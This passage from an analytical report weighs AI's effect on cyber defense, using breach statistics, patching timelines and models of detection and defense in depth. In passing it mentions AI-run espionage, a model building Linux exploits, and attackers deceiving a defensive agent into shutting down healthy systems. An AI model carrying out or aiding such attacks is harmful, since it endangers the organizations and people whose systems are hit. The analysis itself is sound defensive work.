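Chismon still recommended that defenders use AI, starting with low-risk work such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts. He offered five tests for judging whether to automate an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Their names suggest that reach means how many systems the action touches, impact how much damage a mistake would do, criticality how important the affected systems are, predictability whether anyone can tell beforehand what the action will do, and reversibility whether they can undo it. The table applies the tests to one typical action from each control. Its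 entries are illustrative and would differ for a particular firm.

| Action | Reach | Impact of a mistake | Criticality | Predictability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and response: cut one laptop off the network | One person | An idle employee | Low | High | Minutes |
| Identity hygiene: disable one leaked key | Every program that uses it | Those programs stop | Varies | Low if nobody knows who uses it | Minutes, if disabled and not deleted |
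| Segmentation: block traffic between two departments | Both departments | A business process stops | Varies | Low without a map of traffic | Minutes, once someone finds the cause |
| Patching: update the remote-access gateway | All remote staff | Nobody can log in from outside | High | Fair after testing | Hours or more if the device fails |

By these tests, an agent can take over parts of detection and response well before it can patch important devices unsupervised. Chismon's argument therefore applies least to quick containment, the defensive work that autonomous attackers make most urgent.

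A defender facing a faster attacker also needs less certainty before acting. Suppose a person needs an hour to check an alert and a completed intrusion costs $100,000. If intrusion times are exponential, as in the detection race, an intruder who needs 120 hours on average has a 0.8 percent chance of finishing during that hour, while an agent that needs five hours on average has an 18 percent chance. If the alert is real, waiting therefore costs about $830 on average against the slow intruder and $18,000 against the fast one. If the alert is false, acting at once interrupts work for no benefit, which might cost $200 for a laptop and $50,000 for a payment server. The table gives the probability that the alert is real above which acting at once is cheaper than waiting for the person.

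| Machine to cut off | Intruder needs 120 hours | Intruder needs five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 19% | 1% |
| Payment server | 98% | 73% |

Against the fast attacker, the firm should cut off a laptop on almost any credible alert. It should still usually wait before cutting off the payment server, as Chismon's reasoning implies, unless the alert is very reliable. This gives firms a reason to make wrong cut-offs less expensive. If a second payment server could take over at once and a wrong cut-off cost $5,000, the threshold for cutting off the server against the fast attacker would fall from 73 percent to 22 percent.

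The NCSC expects the limits on automation to loosen. It is building a system called Cyber Shield, and Computer Weekly reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, envisaged agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. Chismon considers making such actions safe enough an unsolved problem, and advises organizations to keep improving their security in traditional ways until it is solved.

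### The defender's home ground

The argument that AI favors defenders rests on the fact that most of an intrusion takes place on the defender's own machines. In a 2025 study at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and considered how AI might change each. He found no single answer, but several of the defender's advantages grow as AI improves.

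Defenders decide which machines can connect, what each account may do and which software to run. Setting this up well is tedious, and the main US government catalog of security controls is almost 500 pages long. Large firms employ teams to do it, but most small firms don't. Lohn expects that if expert-level AI becomes widely available, a small firm could configure its network as well as a large one and might be harder to attack, because it has less to protect. This particularly favors identity hygiene and segmentation, because the firm can make these changes before an attack and test them at a quiet hour.

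Defenders can also change their systems during an attack, for example by making the intruder's target server unreachable or disabling a password it stole. People can prepare such changes in advance, and a defensive agent could adapt them to the attack. But an attacker who deceives that agent could get it to shut down healthy systems.

Defenders' knowledge of their own network is a less secure advantage. They can record almost anything that happens on their machines, and AI can read logs that human analysts have to throw away. Yet Rob Joyce, when he ran the National Security Agency's hacking team, said that his team came to know a target network better than the people who had designed it. Organizations often lose track of what they own, and an attacker's agent can make an inventory too. AI would help detection most in firms that already keep good logs.

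Lohn also argued that defenders can run more powerful models during an attack. A defender can scan a gigabyte of software with any model it can afford. An intruder must either run a small model on the captured machine or send the data out, and risks discovery either way. The argument holds for bulk analysis, but an agent on a rented server needs to send only short commands and read the replies, so the attacker can also use a large model for much of an ordinary intrusion.

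Defenders can also get a head start, because a software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, or before attackers have access to an equally good model. Anthropic tried to give defenders this lead through Project Glasswing, which offered its Mythos model to selected organizations. According to *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck*, the project grew from 11 firms to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. OpenAI has a similar program for defenders, with different levels of access. A Lawfare article argued that neither company has a concrete plan for turning model access into protection for the organizations that need it most.

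*Cybersecurity's Bottleneck* raises a related objection, that scanning leads to fixes only when the owner can rebuild the code. A water company whose pumps run on equipment it can't patch just gets a longer list of known weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse*, written after the release of Mythos, argues more generally that defensive AI helps those who can absorb its findings and ship fixes, while everyone else mostly learns about flaws sooner. Lohn anticipated this in 2025, writing that installing patches usually takes much longer than developing them and that AI could help more by testing updates than by writing them. If he is right, a tool that checks in ten minutes whether an update will break the payroll system would do more for patching than another tool that finds flaws.

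### Many attackers against many layers

In December 2025, after Anthropic disclosed the AI-run espionage campaign, Lohn warned in an op-ed, *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), that adaptive attackers at large scale could break defense in depth, the practice of putting several barriers in an intruder's way. By May 2026 he had worked out how many barriers it would take for the defense to hold, and his result was more encouraging than the op-ed.

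In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) began with attackers who each try something different. An attacker who gets past each of n independent barriers with probability p gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. With ten barriers that each fail 43 percent of the time, there is about a one in a thousand chance that any of five attackers succeeds. To keep the same risk against five million attackers, the defender needs only 17 more barriers, because each one cuts an attacker's chance of getting through by more than half.

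He then let the attackers learn, so that a barrier an attacker has broken stays broken for that attacker until the defender notices the attack, removes the attacker and repairs everything. In his example there are 15 barriers, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender notices five percent of attempts. To succeed, an attacker therefore has to make nearly 300 attempts without being noticed. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is below five percent. Doubling the share of attempts that the defender notices lowers that chance to about one in a hundred million.

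By the same arithmetic, the chance of a breach rises to 59 percent if the defender notices four percent of attempts instead of five, and a breach is practically certain at 2.5 percent. The result therefore supports detection more strongly than it first seems to, but it depends heavily on the detection rate, which few organizations know.

It also depends on having 15 independent barriers, and security products that one administrator's account can switch off are not independent. Identity hygiene and segmentation provide separate barriers only when different credentials guard different parts of the network. Lohn's assumption that the defender repairs everything after each discovery is also generous, since repairs include patching, which is slow. But he leaves out a benefit to defenders. Changing a password because of one attacker also stops every other attacker who had learned it.

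### Opposite movements inside one balance

These arguments can all be partly right, because they concern different controls. Suppose a firm faces 100 intrusion attempts a year, half through software flaws and half through stolen passwords. Patching stops 40 of the 50 attempts through flaws, and login checks stop 20 of the 50 with passwords, so 40 attempts succeed. Then AI helps attackers exploit flaws sooner, and patching stops only 20. AI also helps the firm find neglected accounts and give their owners hardware keys, and the login checks now stop 40. The total number of successful attempts is still 40, so measuring only the overall success rate would hide the fact that the firm's larger problem has moved from passwords to flaws.

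Slayton's insistence on assessing specific operations therefore applies within a single firm as well as between states. A firm deciding what to fund next will learn more from checking which of the premises hold for each control than from asking which side AI favors overall. Most of the premises can be tested by measurement.

| Premise | Controls it affects most | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' and defenders' tools find the same flaws | Patching | Run different agents on the same code and count the overlap |
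| Organizations install most fixes before attackers use the flaws | Patching | Compare installation dates with the first attacks |
| Automated defensive changes often break live services | Patching, segmentation, response | Have agents make changes on a realistic copy of a network and count the outages |
| An intruder must pass many independent barriers | Identity hygiene, segmentation | Give a test agent one stolen account and count the barriers that still stop it |
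| Defenders notice at least a few percent of an agent's attempts | Detection and response | Run agents against a monitored network and count the alerts that staff act on |

Chismon's point about answerability is harder to test because it depends partly on what organizations choose to accept. If a board decides in advance that nobody will lose their job over a laptop disconnected by mistake, the defender's agent can act on that laptop as quickly as the attacker's agent can.

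## What breach reports show about entry, movement and detection

We can use two large annual reports on real intrusions to test some of these premises. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, law enforcement agencies and insurers. Analysts at Verizon, the US telecoms company, convert the records to a common vocabulary. They counted more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025, including only incidents where somebody confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) has a narrower base, drawing on the more than 500,000 hours that staff at Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, spent investigating intrusions in 2025.

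Neither Verizon's nor Mandiant's data is a random sample. Verizon's contributors change every year, and for this edition it also gathered records in bulk from public extortion campaigns, so one campaign against a popular program can add many breaches of the same kind. The criminals behind such campaigns also repost old thefts and invent victims. Verizon compared the gangs' published victim lists with payments into their crypto wallets and found that the median gang had collected from about 9 percent of the victims it listed. In a separate sample of ransomware cases, 31 percent of victims paid. Mandiant has less trouble with invented victims because its staff investigate the intrusions themselves, but it sees only organizations that call in outside help, which teams that stop an intruder within an hour rarely need.

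### Ways in

Exploited vulnerabilities were the first step in 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's report, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Credential abuse, or logging in with somebody else's password or key, fell from 22 percent to 13 percent and lost first place for the first time in the report's 19 years. In Mandiant's cases, exploits have been the most common first step for six years in a row. The table compares the two firms' figures and adds Mandiant's separate counts for ransomware and for intrusions into cloud services. A dash marks a method with no separate figure.

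| First step | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, ransomware | Mandiant, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Phishing by email or other message | 16% | 6% | – | 15% |
| Voice phishing or other live deception | 6% | 11% | – | 23% |
| Guessed passwords | – | – | 20% | – |
| Earlier compromise by another group | – | 10% | 30% | – |

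Part of the reported nine-point fall in credential abuse comes from a change in Verizon's categories. This year Verizon began to count pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker talks to the victim live, often by phone, and invents a story to get access. Under the old categories, credential abuse would have been 16 percent, a fall of six points.

The most common entry method also depends on what the intruder is attacking. In the cloud cases, exploits account for only 6 percent of entries, while phishing of both kinds and stolen credentials together account for 54 percent. A firm that rents most of its software as online services has less to patch itself, and these figures suggest it should worry first about accounts. In ransomware cases, guessed and stolen passwords together make up 30 percent, slightly more than exploits.

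The shares can change a lot from year to year. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, exploits fell from 64 percent of Mandiant's cases in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. A few campaigns probably account for much of the change.

Exploits began a third of intrusions, but faster patching would not necessarily have stopped all of them. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days, meaning attackers exploited them before a fix was available. Attackers kept using at least two of them after the fixes came out, so prompt patching would have prevented some of the later intrusions.

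### What accounts do after entry

The 13 percent for credential abuse counts only breaches where it was the first step investigators could establish. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39 percent of breaches, so in about 26 percent it came only after the first step, twice as many as began with it. Counting exploited vulnerabilities the same way raises their share only from 31 to 32 percent. Intruders use flaws mostly to get in, but they use other people's accounts throughout an intrusion.

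For the federal break-in of July 2024, a count of first steps would record the GeoServer flaw and miss the password guessing that followed.

Some of those 26 points still reflect how intruders got in. If a caller tricks an employee into revealing a password and then logs in with it, pretexting is the first step and credential abuse the second, even though the login is what lets the caller in. A hardware key would stop that login, so 39 percent is a better guide than 13 percent to how often identity hygiene is relevant. But better identity hygiene would not prevent all of that 39 percent, because an intruder who controls a machine can sometimes use the accounts already logged in there.

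Mandiant's categories also understate the role of stolen credentials. Mandiant counts them as the way in when the first trace of the attacker is a login with a valid account. If one criminal group steals a password and passes the access to another, the case may count as an earlier compromise instead. A summary from SANS, a security training organization, describes the role of stolen credentials as "possibly underreported."

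The best figure on movement inside the network comes from Mandiant, which found that intruders used remote services in 31 percent of its investigations. These services, such as the Windows feature that lets someone operate one computer from another, normally require a valid account and a network connection between the two machines. Narrower permissions would deny intruders the account and segmentation would block the connection, so the figure supports both controls but doesn't show which would have worked better.

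The prices criminals charge each other give a rough idea of what permissions are worth. Verizon examined offers from initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell the access. An ordinary account typically sold for about $700 and an administrator's for about $1,300. Buyers pay nearly twice as much for an account that saves them the work of raising their privileges, so a firm with fewer administrator accounts has fewer of these more valuable accounts to lose.

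Firms are slow to fix such problems. In a sample of outside suppliers' cloud systems, it took about a month to correct half of the missing or faulty MFA settings, but almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. Verizon reported a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw known to be exploited. The comparison is loose because the samples differ and the one for passwords and permissions is small, but it suggests that many firms have more room to improve on permissions than on patching.

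Verizon also reports that, among ransomware victims whose passwords had leaked during the year, half had a leak within the 95 days before the attack. This timing is weak evidence that the leaks led to the attacks, because small organizations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year. If seven leaks fell at random through the year, there would be an 88 percent chance of at least one in any given 95 days.

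### How long intruders stay unnoticed

The median dwell time in Mandiant's cases rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, still far below the 416 days of 2011. The recent rise probably reflects a different mix of intruders more than worse detection. Espionage groups, whose median dwell time was 122 days, made up 16 percent of the groups Mandiant encountered, up from 8 percent. North Korean IT workers also had a median dwell time of 122 days. They get hired under false identities and stay as long as they can, so their dwell time is largely the length of their employment.

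Organizations found 52 percent of the intrusions themselves, up from 43 percent, with a median dwell time of nine days, one day less than the year before. Outsiders such as the police reported 34 percent, after a median of 25 days. In the other 14 percent, the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note, after seven days. Detection after nine days is far too slow against an agent that needs hours. But the nine-day median comes from intruders who often hid on purpose, so it is a poor estimate of how long a team would take to notice a noisy agent.

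Dwell time can also fall because ransomware gangs move faster, even if defenders get no better at detecting them. A ransom note ends the dwell time, and the attackers were the most common source of notification in ransomware cases, at 44 percent. Their notes arrived after a median of five days, while organizations that found the intrusion on their own took a median of 12.

This effect could be large. In the earlier detection race, a team that takes an average of 24 hours to detect an intruder had an 83 percent chance of doing so in time when the intruder needed an average of 120 hours to finish, and a 17 percent chance when the intruder needed five. If a ransom note reveals the intrusion when the intruder finishes, the same change cuts average dwell time from 20 hours to about four. A report that showed only dwell time would make this look like better defense. The share of intrusions that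 organizations detect themselves before the attacker finishes is a safer measure.

Both firms also found that intruders increasingly use software that the victim's own administrators might use. In Verizon's cases of complex intrusion, the use of legitimate remote management tools more than tripled in a year, while the use of backdoors, which give an intruder hidden access, fell by 27 percent. Mandiant saw the attack tool Cobalt Strike in 28 percent of investigations in 2021 and in 2 percent in 2025. Monitoring that looks only for known malicious programs will therefore miss more intrusions. Defenders have to notice when an account or tool does something unusual, which is easier when each account is used for only a few tasks.

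The longest intrusions often involve devices that can't run monitoring software. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's announcement of its report (Kutscher, 2026), describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while many firms keep logs for only 90. In some cases the intruders probably captured valid passwords on a network device and used them to log in to the system that ran the victim's virtual machines. There they copied the servers that manage everyone's accounts and searched the switched-off copies. This set off no alarms, so more analysts would not have helped much. Separate credentials for the virtual machine system, and a network rule that kept ordinary devices away from it, could have kept the intruders out.

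### Twenty-two seconds

In some intrusions, one criminal group gets a foothold, often by tricking people into installing a fake update, and a second group does the damage. Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's earliest activity and the second group's fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The 22 seconds is the time between one group breaking in and a second group getting access, not the time an AI or anybody else took to break in and take over a network. The first group used to advertise its access on criminal forums and wait for a buyer. Now it often has an arrangement with the second group beforehand, and its malware automatically installs that group's tools as soon as it runs. The second group may not touch the network until much later. Only 9 percent of Mandiant's incidents in 2025 involved this division of labor, up from 4 percent in 2022.

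In a 2025 case, an employee's browser visited a compromised website and picked up a malicious program posing as an update. About 70 minutes later the program installed a ransomware group's tool, and about 45 minutes after that the group began working by hand. The defender had almost two hours in which cleaning one computer could have ended the intrusion, but nobody cleaned it. The group stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and encrypted the systems.

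Another of Mandiant's clients suffered two such intrusions in succession. In both, an employee downloaded a malicious copy of a popular program, and the same group gained access and passed it to another. The first intrusion ended in ransomware. The second began while the client was still recovering, and its security team removed the intruders within two hours, before they had done much harm. The faster response to the same kind of entry is good evidence for the value of detection. But the access went to a different group the second time, and Mandiant's investigators were already at work there, which is more attention than most firms can sustain in an ordinary month.

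CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* put the average breakout time, from entry to lateral movement, at 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. In the federal break-in, the same step took up to three days. The average covers only intruders who reached a second machine, and it measures the time until they began to move, not until they stole data. Even so, a team that checks new alerts once an hour will usually be too late to keep such an intruder on one machine. Mandiant reported that AI did not directly cause the breaches it saw in 2025, so the case for quick containment does not depend on autonomous attackers, though they would strengthen it.

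### From breach shares to priorities

The entry shares do not rank controls. Exploits are the most common way in, but that does not make patching the most important control. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, warns against a similar mistake. Ransomware appeared in 48 percent of the breaches, but that does not mean an organization has a 48 percent chance of being hit. The data leave out attacks that failed or were blocked, intrusions that nobody has found, and incidents that no contributor recorded well enough.

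Breach reports leave out the attacks that controls stopped, which can distort a ranking, as the hypothetical firm with 100 attempts a year shows. Ten of its 20 successful intruders used passwords, six used zero-days and four used known flaws. If the monitoring team stops half of each kind, a breach report on that firm would put known flaws last, at 20 percent. Yet patching prevented 33 breaches a year, more than any other control. Breach shares cover only the attacks that existing controls let through, so they are better evidence of where a firm could still improve than of how much each control already helps, and they don't include the cost of improving.

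Breach reports undercount the successes of segmentation more than those of other controls. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data got out, so its breach statistics leave out cases where an internal boundary kept an intruder away from the data.

The share of breaches that begin with exploits can also rise without any increase in their number. If 200 of 1,000 breaches began with exploits one year and that number did not change the next, the share would reach 31 percent if all other breaches fell from 800 to 445. Verizon counted more breaches than ever, which makes so large a fall unlikely, but it also added contributors and sources. It is hard to say how much of the rise from 20 to 31 percent reflects more attacks through software flaws.

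### Whether AI caused the shift

Breach records seldom show whether a person or an agent ran the commands. Verizon's analysts doubted that victims could see attackers' use of AI, so they asked Anthropic for data on the attackers. Anthropic supplied records on 793 malicious users it had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Anthropic rated fewer than 1 percent of the users as high or critical risks.

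AI mostly helped attackers with familiar methods. The median technique in the data already appeared in 55 known malicious programs or attack tools, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a rare technique. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect, and that defenses need to get faster but do not need to be reinvented.

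The data give some reason to doubt that AI caused the rise in exploits. Users seeking AI help with getting in asked most often about phishing, at 44 percent, compared with 32 percent for exploiting flaws, but phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16 percent. If AI help had been changing how intruders get in, that share should have risen first. The comparison is weak, because the users all came from one company's service and a request for help is not a successful attack. AI might also improve exploits more than it improves emails.

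Verizon's report did not say that AI caused the shift, and its analysts say their method finds patterns but cannot prove causes. In its press release, Verizon (2026) went further and wrote that AI was "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry," though it noted that the 2025 data came before the latest models. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) rejected the AI explanation because of that timing and blamed slow patching. Slow patching is a plausible cause, since the median organization had 16 known exploited flaws to patch, up from 11, and fixed a smaller share of them. But attackers may also have chosen different targets, and Verizon's data cannot separate the two explanations.

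Verizon's records end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December, months before the frameworks in CISA's 2026 alert became a common problem, so both are best read as a baseline. If autonomous attackers are changing which controls matter, the next editions might show shorter breakout times and more ransom notes that arrive before the security team notices anything. Verizon's analysts wrote that their own conclusion about AI might be obsolete by the time they published it.

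## Time to exploit against time to patch

Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in about a third of the intrusions in both Verizon's and Mandiant's data. The number of those intrusions that faster patching could have prevented depends on how soon attackers use a flaw and how long organizations take to install the fix.

### What an average of minus seven days means

Mandiant calculates the average time to exploit by counting the days from the fix to the first known attack for each flaw it knows attackers have used. Its estimate for 2025 was −7 days, meaning that the first known attack came an average of seven days before the fix. The earlier figures in the table come from reports of Mandiant's previous analyses in SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds,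 Mandiant finds*.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days |

The average combines flaws that attackers used before a fix existed with flaws they used afterwards, so it does not mean that attackers have a week's lead on every flaw. A single slow case can also change the average a lot. Suppose attackers used six of ten flaws 20 days before the fix, three 10 days after it, and one 150 days after it. The average is six days after the fix. If they had used the last flaw 20 days after the fix instead, the average would be seven days before it.

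According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, attackers used 97 of the 138 flaws exploited in 2023 before a fix existed, so no firm could have patched those in time. They used the other 41 only after a fix was available. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reported that attackers used 29 percent of the 41 within a week of the fix and 56 percent within a month. A firm that installed every fix in exactly a week would therefore have patched about 29 of the 138 flaws before the first attack, and a firm that took a month would have patched about 18.

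Some of the fall in average time to exploit since 2018 may come from how analysts collect the data. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a Mandiant study of 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, counted exploitation from the first reported attack that had a specific date. Metrick and colleagues warned that some earlier attacks had probably gone unnoticed. As defenders get better at discovering early attacks, the average falls even if attackers are no faster.

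The average time to exploit also depends on which flaws are counted. Metrick and colleagues included old flaws if the first known attack came during the period they studied, and one dated from 2010. A single delay of nine years adds about 55 days to an average over 60 flaws, unless analysts exclude it. The 2023 sample contained only flaws disclosed that year, and Mandiant published its analysis in October 2024, so no delay in that sample could be longer than 22 months.

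The number of zero-days has not grown steadily either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. More than half of the 2025 total were in products for individual users, such as phones and browsers, and the largest group identified as using zero-days was companies that sell surveillance tools. Those flaws are a serious risk to a journalist whose phone a government wants to read, but they are a small part of the risk to most company networks.

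### A newer count with a longer tail

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, measured time to exploit differently, from the publication of a flaw's CVE number, its public identifier, to the earliest evidence of an attack. He works for the security company VulnCheck, which keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. For the 495 flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, the median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

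His median is far longer than Mandiant's average partly because VulnCheck adds a flaw whenever it first learns of an attack, however old the flaw is. In addition, a third of its 2026 entries are flaws in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins, which rarely feature in the large intrusions that Mandiant investigates. The table groups the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of his analysis.

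| First evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share in the top row returned in 2026 to about its 2024 level, which VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) put at 23.6 percent. This count gives no sign that attackers are increasingly ahead of publication. The median fell because fewer of the newly listed flaws were years old. The drop doesn't show that early attacks got faster, because the share of flaws attacked by the end of the first month was 38 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026.

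Patch speed matters most for the flaws in the second row, however, and their number did grow. VulnCheck found 75 of them in six months, almost as many as the 80 in all of 2025. Half a year of data is weak evidence, and a flaw moves from the first row to the second if the software's maker publishes it a few days sooner. But if autonomous attackers were turning published flaws into attacks more quickly, the change would appear first in this row.

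### Slower patching with the same output

Defenders got slower over the same period. Tenable, which supplied some of Verizon's data, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that the median time to full patching rose from 32 days to 43. In Verizon's figures, the share of known exploited flaws that organizations fully fixed fell from 38 percent to 26 percent, while the median organization had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11.

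Patching teams seem to have more work rather than to be making less effort. Thirty-eight percent of 11 flaws and 26 percent of 16 flaws both come to about 4.2. This calculation is rough, because it combines a typical count with an overall share, but it fits a team that fixes about as many flaws as before while the number it has to fix grows by nearly half. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* describes the same pattern in records from Qualys, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities. Attackers exploited 88 percent of 52 flaws that Qualys tracked faster than organizations fixed them, and had a working exploit for about half of the 52 before a patch existed.

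The 43-day median probably also understates how long patching takes. If organizations finish only a quarter of the fixes, a median over all the flaws can't be calculated, so the figure presumably covers only completed fixes. The unfinished ones are often in software that is awkward to patch. Tenable found the highest share of unpatched machines in development tools, followed by the software that runs virtual machines and by remote management tools. Restarting a virtual machine host, for example, may interrupt every server on it.

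Patching quickly carries risks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends staggering patches to network devices to avoid disrupting the business. deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, writes in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) that attackers sometimes plant malicious code in software libraries. Installing each new version at once can therefore install the attack, but waiting leaves the old flaws in place. He also writes that most organizations could not fix every flaw even before AI.

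### Choosing what to fix

Most flaws don't need an urgent fix, because nobody attacks them. For every 1,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added only 14 to its list of exploited flaws. Even a public exploit is a poor sign that attacks will follow. Of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had public exploit code, 72 percent had no known attacks when Mandiant analyzed them.

A team with limited capacity can therefore gain more by fixing the riskiest flaws first than by working faster. Suppose a firm has 1,000 open flaws, attackers will use 14 of them, and the team can fix 100 in time. If the team picks flaws without regard to risk, it will fix 1.4 of those 14 on average, and doubling its capacity would raise that only to 2.8. Suppose it instead starts with the 70 flaws that pass a filter like the one FIRST uses, which keeps about 7 percent. If the filter catches 11 of the 14,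 the team can fix all 11 and still have time for 30 other flaws. Even if the filter caught only three, the team would fix more of the 14 than it would by doubling its capacity without the filter.

FIRST's filter passes a flaw if it is on the US list of known exploited vulnerabilities or if the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates a more than 10 percent chance that attackers will use it in the next 30 days. EPSS scores are most useful when they are high before attacks begin, and that has become rarer. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counted 338 flaws in 2024 with a score of at least 70 percent and no confirmed attack, but only 65 in 2025. The scores might have become more accurate, or attackers might now act on the same promising flaws sooner. Either way, a team that waits for a high score has less time left to patch when it arrives.

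CISA, which created the list in 2021, at first made federal agencies fix every flaw on it by a deadline. It required them to report their progress but did not penalize late agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced this with a directive that requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists the four criteria: whether attackers can reach the machine, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. These criteria determine which of 16 tiers a flaw falls into, according to Tenable. In the most dangerous tiers, agencies have three days to patch and must also examine the machine for signs of a break-in.

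In the 2024 federal break-in, a three-day deadline would have expired on 18 July, too late to protect the first GeoServer but in time for the second. The examination might have helped more than the patch, because it would have given the agency a reason to look for intruders about 13 days before its staff noticed them.

CISA's list also misses many exploited flaws. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to see what attackers try. Only 12 of the 61 newly exploited flaws used against these machines in the first half of 2026 were on the list. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 exploited flaws in the same period, compared with 82 on CISA's list. Some of the difference comes from niche software that federal agencies don't run but a small firm with a WordPress site may well run.

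### The surge of 2026

The queue of fixes is growing, partly because AI tools are finding flaws that people had missed for years. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* covers the NCSC's warning that decades of insecure code could produce a rush of updates across all of an organization's software. By November the rush was visible in the Linux kernel, the core of most servers. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, said its developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, as Martin reported.

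But the published totals exaggerate the surge. VulnCheck counted 45 percent more CVE numbers in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while Flashpoint, which collects disclosures itself, saw a rise of only 8 percent. Atkinson attributes part of the difference to a 3,119 percent increase in the CVE numbers VulnCheck itself issues, many of them for a backlog of flaws that had never had one. That increase was also one reason FIRST raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 CVE numbers.

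AI has also reduced the effort of finding flaws faster than the effort of fixing them. In the final of a 2025 US government competition, seven autonomous systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and 18 real ones, and produced patches for 11 of the real ones, Atkinson reports.

By the summer, attacks had not risen as much as CVE numbers. VulnCheck added 10 percent more flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, compared with the 45 percent rise in CVE numbers. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws that AI tools had helped find and learned of attacks on 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, of which 126 had CVE numbers and one had known attacks. Garrity concluded that people had overhyped AI discovery relative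 to the evidence.

The low rate in his data shows only that attackers are no more likely than usual to use a flaw that defenders' tools found and the maker published. The data end in June, and the median time from publication to first evidence of attack is 80 days, so many flaws published that spring would not yet show such evidence. The 1,061 flaws also include only those whose finders took public credit, usually after telling the maker. Criminals don't ask for credit, so any flaw that attackers found first with AI would be missing from the count.

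Later evidence on new flaws is consistent with this. In November, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that involved only weaknesses defenders already knew about. Patching can therefore help against this first wave if the weaknesses are flaws with available fixes, rather than weak passwords or exposed services.

### From a fix to a working attack

Attackers can compare the software before and after an update to find the flaw it fixes. Once they have found it, the time they need to write an exploit limits how long a careful firm can test the update before installing it. For two Linux flaws, that time can be less than a day, because Anthropic's Mythos model built each exploit in under a day. Two successes don't show how often the model would succeed, and attackers would still have to turn a laboratory exploit into an attack on a particular company.

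Attackers already exploited easy flaws about as fast without AI, and AI can't shorten a delay of hours by much. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws from 2018 and 2019 for which possible attacks began within two days of exploit code being published, and attackers used two flaws within hours of the fix's release. In late 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, attackers took days to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in a popular framework for building websites.

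Flaws that are harder to exploit have given defenders more time to patch. Mandiant compared two flaws from 2023. Attackers quickly used a login flaw in a WordPress payment plugin after an exploit appeared, because the flaw was simple and they could automate the attack. They took much longer to use a memory flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, despite immediate publicity and public exploits, because they had to defeat several of the devices' protections one after another. An agent that can defeat those protections in a day removes that delay. The effect would be largest for devices at the edge of company networks, which are valuable to attackers and which administrators are slowest to restart.

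### When fast patching is decisive

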